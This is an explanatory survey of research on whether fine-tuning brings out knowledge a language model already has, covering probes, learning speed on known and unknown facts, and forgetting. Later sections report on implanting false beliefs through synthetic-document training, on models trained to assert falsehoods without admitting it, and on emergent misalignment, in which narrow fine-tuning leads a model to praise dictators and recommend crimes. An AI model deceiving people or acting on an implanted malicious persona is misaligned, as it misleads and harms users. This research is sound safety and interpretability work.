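Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of trained weights of the same length, *b* is one more trained number, and σ turns the result into a probability. With 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,097 trained numbers. The developer picks the layer where the probe does best on a separate set of questions, then tests the probe on new ones. Its answer to a four-option question is the option it gives the highest probability of being correct.

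The developer then compares the probe's score with the fine-tuned model's 85%. If the probe scores 83%, the base model's activations already separated right answers from wrong ones, which suggests elicitation. If it scores 45%, researchers usually infer that fine-tuning added a new computation. Many results fall in between, like the 72% and 82% that Burns and colleagues measured on language tasks.

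### Dividing a gain between pretraining and fine-tuning

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) used this comparison to find out when small models learn to tell who did what to whom. They pretrained four models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each model then had to mark the words in a sentence that answered a question. For example, one question was "Who took a walk?", paired with a sentence about a dog walking in the park. The score, F1, measures how well the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

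They also trained the probe on a network with random weights, to see how well it did without any pretraining. Their emergence score is the share of the total gain over this random network that the probe achieves on the pretrained one:

*E* = (frozen − random) / (fully fine-tuned − random)

| Parameters, without embeddings | Random network | Frozen model | Full fine-tuning | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
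| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

Larger models have lower emergence scores even though the probe did better on them, because fine-tuning improved by even more. The score therefore depends on how well fine-tuning works as well as on what the base model learned in pretraining, so a lower score doesn't mean that a model learned less in pretraining.

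Griffiths and Musolesi also trained one part of the "frozen" models, the embedding table, which gives each token its starting activations. They did this because pretraining had never used the marker that separates the question from the sentence. In the largest model, the table has about 23 million numbers. In a stricter version, they trained only the marker's embedding and the probe, and pretraining still made a statistically significant difference in the two largest models.

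### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe trains on correct labels, so it may learn the task from them instead of reading what the model knew. Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving the same kind of probe a task whose answers the model can't know. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can do the control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

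Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because this second probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

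The control's random answers have to depend on something that recurs across questions, such as the element in a chemistry question. If each question had its own random answer, no probe could predict the answers to new questions, and every probe that succeeded on the real task would look selective.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to activations from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict which of these activations lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on shuffled ones.

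A high control score isn't always due to the probe, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, and it questions the assumption that activations can't help with a random task. If activations make each word easy to identify, they supply half of what the control task requires.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels, using the same kind of message as EDL. Alice and Bob train a probe on the frozen activations instead of fine-tuning a model, and Alice sends the labels in larger and larger blocks. If the activations make the task easy, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

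| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Message, real labels | Message, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the real labels took far fewer bits to encode. The results were also stable across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a selective one. But as with EDL, a short message can also mean that the rule is easy.

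### Present or easy to reach?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic problem. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. They also contain no less, as long as different texts never produce exactly the same activations. For a sentence *S*, a property *T* and the language model BERT,

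I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = I(*T*; *S*)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another.

Anyone who knows enough chemistry can answer a chemistry question from its wording alone. So even a randomly initialized network's activations contain the answer, in the sense that a powerful enough probe could learn chemistry and work it out from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model, and that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract. A successful probe therefore shows only that a simple classifier can reach the answer after limited training, and whether that counts as knowledge depends on the definition.

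Researchers need a baseline to judge whether a probe can extract information easily. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the part of speech of an English word carries 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Simple word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence reduced this to 0.39 bits, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23, so most of the information came from the word itself. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than the simple vectors.

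Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, avoid part of the problem by applying the same probe to different models and looking only at the difference in scores. Researchers can also compare layers of one model. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), probes on the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B could not recover how many times a word was repeated, but probes from the first layer onward could do so almost perfectly. The network must therefore have computed something that made the count easy to read.

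As with label counts, the most useful baseline would be a model that lacks only the chemistry. If the same probe scores 80% on the base model and 35% on the baseline, the probe can't have learned most of the chemistry from its labels.

### What a linear probe can miss

A low score can be misleading too. Suppose the activations record the electric charges of two particles, and the probe has to predict whether the particles attract each other, which they do if their charges are opposite. A linear probe can only add up separate evidence from each charge, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right. A small neural network could get all four, but it is also better at learning the task itself.

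Vision researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) tested 18 training methods on 19 tasks, such as recognizing flowers, detecting tumors and counting objects. With 1,000 labels per task, a network pretrained on labeled photographs averaged 57.3% with a linear probe and 65.6% with fine-tuning.

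The choice of test also changed which methods looked best. A network taken from an image generator scored 43.3% with a linear probe, ahead of two networks trained to work out how pieces of an image fit together. After fine-tuning, both clearly beat it. Zhai and colleagues found smaller discrepancies for other methods and attributed them to useful representations "just without linear separability".

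That explanation is plausible, but 1,000 labels may also have taught the networks something new, and the 8.3-point gap fits both accounts. So a large gap is weaker evidence of teaching than a small gap is of elicitation. A probe on a language model can also score low because a problem takes several steps of written reasoning. If the probe reads the activations before the model starts writing, it may find no answer, even if the model would have worked it out.

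### Facts that a model doesn't express

Probes give better evidence about isolated facts, because learning who wrote one book doesn't help a probe work out who wrote another. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. It kept the facts used to train the probe separate from the test facts, so the probe couldn't learn the test answers from its training data.

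For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one. They defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it writes the answer or calls it correct when asked, or from a linear probe on its activations.

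One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Matching each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, asking the model to check each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" highest, though the model had not written that answer in 1,000 attempts.

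On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score did. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A developer who relied on repeated sampling would have concluded that the model didn't know these facts.

The probe might have learned to recognize answers the model assigns high probability, rather than correct ones, because its positive examples were the model's own top answers and its negative examples were wrong answers sampled with extra randomness. But that wouldn't explain why the probe chose answers like "Volvo Buses", which the model gave a very low probability.

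The knowledge was hard to use even with the probe. Picking the probe's highest-scoring answer from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, though it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues also ran their tests on finished chat models rather than base models. Their result is strong evidence that latent knowledge exists, but it doesn't show how much of a base model's improvement comes from that knowledge.

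### Counts that the output layer can't read

Language models often miscount items in a text. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues found in *The Unembedding Bottleneck* that linear probes could read the correct single-digit count through the final layer. The problem was in the output table, which holds a list of weights for each token. The model scores each token by multiplying its activations by that token's weights and adding up the results. The digits' weights were at right angles to the directions that encoded the count, so changing the count didn't change the digits' scores.

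The researchers then used a LoRA adapter to adjust the output table, changing about 0.001% of the parameters. This restored counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models. Since the adapter didn't change the earlier layers, those layers must already have computed the counts. This is much better evidence of elicitation than the probe or the small number of parameters alone.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found the same mismatch, but repairing it gave mixed results. Retraining the 36,864 output weights for nine digits in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% when the model could write anything. A LoRA adapter with 7.67 million parameters on the attention layers reached 83.1% in free writing.

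Garcia's probes may have made the model look closer to the answer than it was. They read the average of the activations at the words naming the items to be counted, while the output layer reads only the activations at the last token. Picking out those words was already part of the task. The model still had to move the count to the last token, and the adapter seems to have improved that step.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

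A probe can read information that plays no part in the model's answers. To get causal evidence, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. With this method, the researchers extracted count information from individual tokens and transferred it to a different context, which is stronger evidence than reading the count with a probe.

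Researchers can also remove information from a model to see what depends on it. Nikoulina and colleagues showed that removing linguistic properties from a language model makes it worse at predicting words, and that the damage is greater for properties more closely tied to the text. To explain a gain from fine-tuning, a developer could take the base model, remove the information the probe reads, and then fine-tune the model as before. If the chemistry model then reached 50% instead of 85%, the gain would have depended on the removed information.

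Griffiths and Musolesi tried something close to this by disabling, before fine-tuning, neurons whose activity tracked the person or thing performing an action. Scores on questions about the performer fell by 2 to 3 points in the two smallest models and rose by 14.4 points in the largest, though each result came from a single run. The largest model evidently didn't need those neurons to learn the task. It may still have relied on what it learned in pretraining, because other neurons could have carried the same information.

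## Are known, unknown and contradicted facts learned differently?

Besides probing the base model before fine-tuning, researchers can sort the training examples by what it already knows and compare how quickly it learns each group during fine-tuning. If it learns the known answers much faster than the rest, they conclude that early training mostly brings out knowledge the model already had.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the chemistry model can answer 600 of its 1,000 training questions correctly at least some of the time. After three passes through the data, it gets 570 of those 600 right, but only 40 of the other 400. If its score on new questions has reached 85% by then, the 40 new facts can't explain much of the gain. Both groups share the same model, learning rate and number of steps, so a poorly chosen training procedure is less likely to mislead the developer here than with label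 counts or EDL.

### Sorting facts by sampling answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran this test on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model short factual questions, using 10 different prompts for each question and four worked examples in each prompt. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four grades.

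| Grade | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | The top answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | The top answer is never right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

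Researchers fine-tuned a model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share that asked about facts the model didn't know. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the training answers about known facts but only a small fraction of those about unknown facts. After 50 passes it had learned all of them.

The results on new questions are better evidence of where the gain came from. A model trained on a natural mix of the four grades scored 43.5% at its peak. It answered 98.0% of the highly known questions correctly, 67.6% of the maybe known, 14.1% of the weakly known and 1.8% of the unknown. Given the number of test questions in each grade, the unknown ones contributed only about 0.6 of the 43.5 points. The model could therefore already produce nearly all of these correct answers at least occasionally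 before fine-tuning.

Training for longer did damage. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at its peak and 25.8% once it had learned them all. Its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues call these new mistakes hallucinations with respect to the model's existing knowledge, and fitted a simple equation to them:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

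*K* is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned so far, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, the equation gives about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known facts and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

### Latent knowledge and learning speed

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured the difference in speed directly. They trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their identifiers in a standard catalog, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted its identifier as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

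The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a term it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 to learn one it didn't. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without. Terms it had got right in at least 10% of the samples took one pass on average.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 gene terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. They tested it after every pass and counted a single correct answer as success. By this measure it got 22 of the 379 right, although their identifiers were not in the training data, and almost all of the 22 were among the 40 terms of which it had latent knowledge. This is weaker evidence of elicitation than it appears, because a weakly known term had 20 chances to come out right. Of the 43 gene terms the model knew at the start, 24 came out wrong at least once.

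### Where "unknown" begins

Part of the difference in learning speed follows from how researchers sort the facts. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%, a small change makes the right answer the most likely, whereas a right answer that starts at 0.01% needs a much larger change. A higher starting probability is a reasonable description of latent knowledge, but it varies continuously, and the line between weakly known and unknown depends on how many answers researchers sample. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, all 50 samples will be wrong about 60% of the time, and all 160 samples about 20% of the time.

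The number of prompts also affects which facts are labeled unknown. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than 10, the fine-tuned model could answer more of the test questions they had labeled unknown. They also checked 100 answers that their automatic comparison had marked wrong, and 10 were only worded differently from the expected answer or were more or less specific. Sampling more answers doesn't prevent every labeling error, as the Volvo question in *Inside-Out* showed.

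Ordinary fine-tuning data is harder to sort, since a single response may contain many claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split responses into separate claims and had another model write five questions about each. They sampled two answers per question from the base model. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. By this rule, Qwen3-4B-Base knew 79.4% of the factual claims in a set of 3,468 conversations, but it may have given conflicting answers about some of them.

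Removing the unknown claims before fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims in the model's biographies of real people from 36.0% to 56.2%. The model also declined 252 of 500 requests for a biography, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and it made about half as many supported claims.

### Other reasons for slow learning

A language model can be slow to learn a fact because the fact's words are rare. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for this in a statistical analysis that included how often each term and identifier appeared in medical papers, and how many diseases experts had linked to the term. At any given point in training, the language model was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a term next if it had latent knowledge of it. They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the number of linked diseases mattered about as much. Each one-standard-deviation increase in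 the logarithm of that number multiplied the rate at which the model learned terms by 2.4, so two standard deviations would multiply it by almost 6. A model may learn a term's identifier more easily when the term is familiar, even if it has never seen the identifier.

Learning can also be slow because the model hasn't yet developed a way to look facts up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on generated biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer, and tested it on new wordings. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after that period.

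During the plateau, the attention layers were learning to carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the fact. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The facts were as new to this model as to one that went through the plateau, so fast learning doesn't prove that a model already knew the facts.

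The trained model made confident wrong guesses about people it had never seen. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. A model that has no information about a person, and whose predictions reflect that, needs 7.6 bits to encode the right birthplace. A model that is confident in a wrong birthplace might give the right one a probability of only 0.05%, and would then need 11 bits. Training has to remove the wrong guess as well as teach the fact, so some facts that researchers label unknown are, in effect, facts that the model contradicts.

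### Is forgetting a sign of new learning?

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people it already knew didn't cause this loss. If this held generally, a developer could treat loss of old knowledge as a sign that fine-tuning had added new facts.

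Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same connection in public models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training set. Within two passes the model had learned how to answer the questions, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts.

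They also tried training only some of the model's layers:

| Layers trained | Unknown facts learned | Known facts in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLP layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All layers, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer the questions but taught it almost none of the new facts. A developer could use this as a test. If the chemistry model still reached 85% when only its attention layers could change, it probably didn't need new facts to reach that score. The test is not yet reliable, because attention layers can store some new information, as the study of adapter capacity found. In an appendix on larger models, Kaplan and colleagues also report that they had to limit training to one of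 the tables of weights in each attention layer to prevent forgetting.

Their next experiment suggests that learning new facts doesn't always damage old ones. They invented place names and assigned each a country. Some names, such as Bergadena, combined pieces of real ones, while others were random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned a million facts of either kind perfectly. Learning the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but learning the codes lowered it by no more than 4.

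Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each name is stored as a list of numbers *k* and each answer as a list *u*. One training step on a new place changes the score of answer *y* for an old place by about

η⟨*u*_y, *u*_new − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_new, *k*_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, *u*_new belongs to the new place's country, *ū* is the average of the answers the model currently predicts, and the angle brackets measure how far two lists overlap. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" therefore also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece, because the two names have similar representations. The random code overlaps much less with Milan, so the push is weaker.

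The model can also learn realistic facts without much forgetting. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the predictions of a lightly trained copy of itself, it learned nearly as many of the 8,000 unknown facts and lost only about 2 points on the held-out facts. So a developer can't conclude that fine-tuning added nothing just because old knowledge survived.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

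A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when someone asks in an unfamiliar way. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed this by training two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on invented capitals. In the first stage, one copy trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other trained on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including questions and instructions. In the second stage, both copies trained on the same new facts, written only as statements.

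Both copies then completed the statements correctly more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers asked for the same capitals as a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), a form neither copy had trained on, the first copy got 0% right and the second got 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts left it at 0%.

The first copy already contained the facts. Jang and colleagues took the activations at the last token before the answer in a statement and inserted them at the same point in the list entry, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Activations from a statement about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), so the inserted activations can't have supplied the answer. Inserting activations from the list entry into statements made the model fail on statements it had been completing correctly.

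A researcher who tested the first copy with list entries would classify all of these facts as unknown. If a little fine-tuning then made the model produce them, the model would seem to have learned new facts unusually fast. In a related experiment, writing 5% of the new facts in the other forms raised accuracy on list entries for the rest to 38%, while paraphrasing the same share as statements raised it to only 0.3%. The practice transferred even when its content was wrong, since a model whose first stage paired every country with another country's capital still got 64% of the list entries right for the new facts.

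This problem may be smaller in models with more varied training. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60% of the list entries without help. The worked examples in Gekhman and colleagues' prompts also show the model what form of answer to give, but they can't rule out every failure of this kind.

### Facts that the model contradicts

Fine-tuning data may also contain claims that conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, because the world has changed or the claims are false. If the model knows that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, training it to answer "London" replaces a known fact instead of adding a new one. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts for this reason.

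To study contradicted facts, researchers can write a true and a false version of the same claim and train copies of one model on them under the same conditions. The two versions share nearly all their words, so rare names can't explain a difference in learning speed. Researchers can then compare how quickly the model learns each version, whether the new claim affects its answers to related questions, and whether the old belief survives. As a check, they can include pairs about events after the pretraining cutoff, where the model has no earlier knowledge of either version. If it still learns the true version faster, the cause must be something other than prior knowledge, such as the true version being easier to guess.

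Researchers say a model believes a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true, which requires more than repeating it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model believed a claim by testing whether it used the claim in related tasks, such as estimating a quantity that depends indirectly on the claim, whether it held on to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim in the same way as true claims.

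Slocum and colleagues compared several ways of making models believe false claims. Only synthetic document fine-tuning did well on all three measures. This method trains a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true. When the researchers had an AI system revise a set of poor documents in different ways, stating the claim directly and consistently across documents mattered most. Realism and the apparent credibility of the source mattered much less. The amount of training data alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a belief is to change.

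Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts and some true ones, with the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt, and then put new false facts in that place. The model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its responses to simple questions without this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

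The false facts ranged from absurd to plausible, and some concerned events after the model's cutoff. On every test, the facts about these later events fell short of what separate training on each fact achieved, though they might seem the easiest to teach because the model had nothing to unlearn. Sutradhar and Roger think that, because the model knew nothing about these events, it attributed the facts to the prompt instead of treating them as its own knowledge.

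When a user pushed back twice, the model also gave up beliefs from the prompt more often than models trained on a single fact gave up theirs. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised its scores, but they warn that the scores became harder to trust because the model had trained on something close to the measure. They also checked the model's activations and found few signs of words such as "false" or "wrong", which is better evidence because the reward didn't depend on activations.

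Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, show how much a model's statements can differ from its internal beliefs. They chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, and made three training sets for each. The first gave the true outcome. The second gave a false outcome, in answers from a model instructed to assert it and never admit that it was false. They removed these instructions before training. The third gave the same false outcome as part of a coherent story about a world in which it had happened.

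They measured the surviving belief in the true outcome with a probe for truthfulness:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. If true statements average 2.0, false ones 0.5 and *s* is 1.0, the result is 1.5. A result below zero means that the probe now rates the false outcome as more true.

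The models stated the false outcome after training on either false version. But most models trained on the coherent story had a surviving belief below zero, while those trained on the bare assertions tended to keep more of the old belief. Measuring only how soon a model gave the new answer would miss this difference.

Different measures of a model's beliefs can give conflicting results. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. It then wrote similarly wrong answers to new questions, so it had learned a general habit as well as the particular errors. When it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, it still gave the right one a higher probability, but the truthfulness probe was less able to distinguish the two. The probe can't show whether fine-tuning changed what the model believes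 or only how its activations represent truth.

Among the models trained on bare assertions, those that still favored the true outcome more strongly also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment) more often.

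## Does broad change from narrow training point to something already present?

Training a model to assert a few falsehoods can also change how it answers unrelated questions. This suggests another test for elicitation. If training on one narrow behavior changes many others in a coherent way, the training data can't have specified those other changes, so they must have come from the base model.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the chemistry model on 1,000 wrong answers about acids. If the model then gets boiling points wrong too, it may simply have learned to give wrong answers. But if it also starts telling people to rob a bank when they need money, the fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation, because none of the examples mentioned banks or crime.

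### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that real models do something similar. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

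They also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as teaching material for a security course, and that model showed little of the broad misalignment. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intent behind the code also mattered.

One explanation is that the training examples change what kind of author the model imitates. Suppose a reckless author is twice as likely as a careful one to write each example. Ten independent examples would then multiply the odds in favor of the reckless author by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In a security course, both authors might be equally likely to write the same flawed code, so the odds wouldn't change. Fine-tuning favors whatever makes the examples easier to predict, though it doesn't calculate these odds explicitly. If the model already associates recklessness in code with recklessness elsewhere, the change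 will spread beyond code.

### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such an author inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many components, called features, of which only a few are active at once. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one.

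The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, where a persona is a character with consistent traits. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones because they make bad advice more likely. On this account, the model then shows those personas' other traits too.

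A model instructed to be wrong wrote the examples of bad advice, so they might have contained subtler traces of misalignment. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment. This is better evidence that training strengthened something the model already had, because a score contains no examples of misaligned behavior to copy.

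The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues chose their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

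Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and found the main directions in which the activations differed, which together define a subspace for each domain. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style, so style doesn't explain most of the overlap.

The next step was to remove the shared subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice:

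*h*′ = *h* − (*v*₁ · *h*)*v*₁ − … − (*v*ₖ · *h*)*v*ₖ

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The subtraction removes the activations' components in those directions. Nadaf also tried removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, and adding it to a model that had received no harmful training.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
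|---|---|---|
| Remove it throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove it only after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | No reduction |
| Add it to the untouched model | Misaligned answers rise from 0.0% to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment |

This is much stronger evidence than breadth alone, which shows that behavior changed in many places but not why. The untouched model had no harmful training data to learn from, so its misaligned answers must have come from what it already contained. The removal experiment connects the same subspace to fine-tuning. Nadaf also chose the subspace in advance, so the choice can't have depended on the outcome.

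But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. Its score for giving bad advice in the domain it trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, and therefore unable to learn the behavior that was supposed to spread. The random control removed as many directions but not necessarily as much of the model's activity, so it doesn't fully rule out a more general disruption.

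Removing the subspace after fine-tuning left almost two-thirds of the misalignment. The fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce it, or the later intervention may have been weaker.

Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security course. Models trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the security-course version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers when the code lacked the innocent explanation, but a step on harmless chat data pushed it harder still. Much of the initial push therefore had nothing to do with bad intent.

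### Where the persona came from

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a finished chat model, so its persona subspace could come from pretraining or from the training that turned it into an assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied this question in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies saved during pretraining. They found a direction for an evil persona within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding directions from early copies to the finished assistant still changed its behavior.

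An evil persona can therefore form in pretraining and survive later training. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't test whether harmful fine-tuning uses that direction, and they used a different model than Nadaf did.

Changing the pretraining data is a more direct test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about AI its models saw and what that text said. All four models still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. This counts against the idea that stories about evil AI are the only source of the misalignment, but it could still come from the many human villains in pretraining text.

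In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that caused misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. The matches included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic criticism. If the models had learned a misaligned persona from such text, fine-tuning on more of it might bring that persona out.

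Training on the documents didn't reliably produce misalignment. Vetter and colleagues paired the documents with suitable prompts and cleaned up their formatting, but the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.58%, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had a model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the rate to as much as 10.83%, with 5% of answers incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate reached 10.42%, compared with 3.96% when the questions and answers were based on random documents, at the same learning rate.

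They suggest that the synthetic examples act as a "pointer" to an existing persona and connect it to the assistant's role. A harmful answer to a user shows the model how its assistant should behave, while a villain's speech in a story doesn't. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from that of some property of model-written text.

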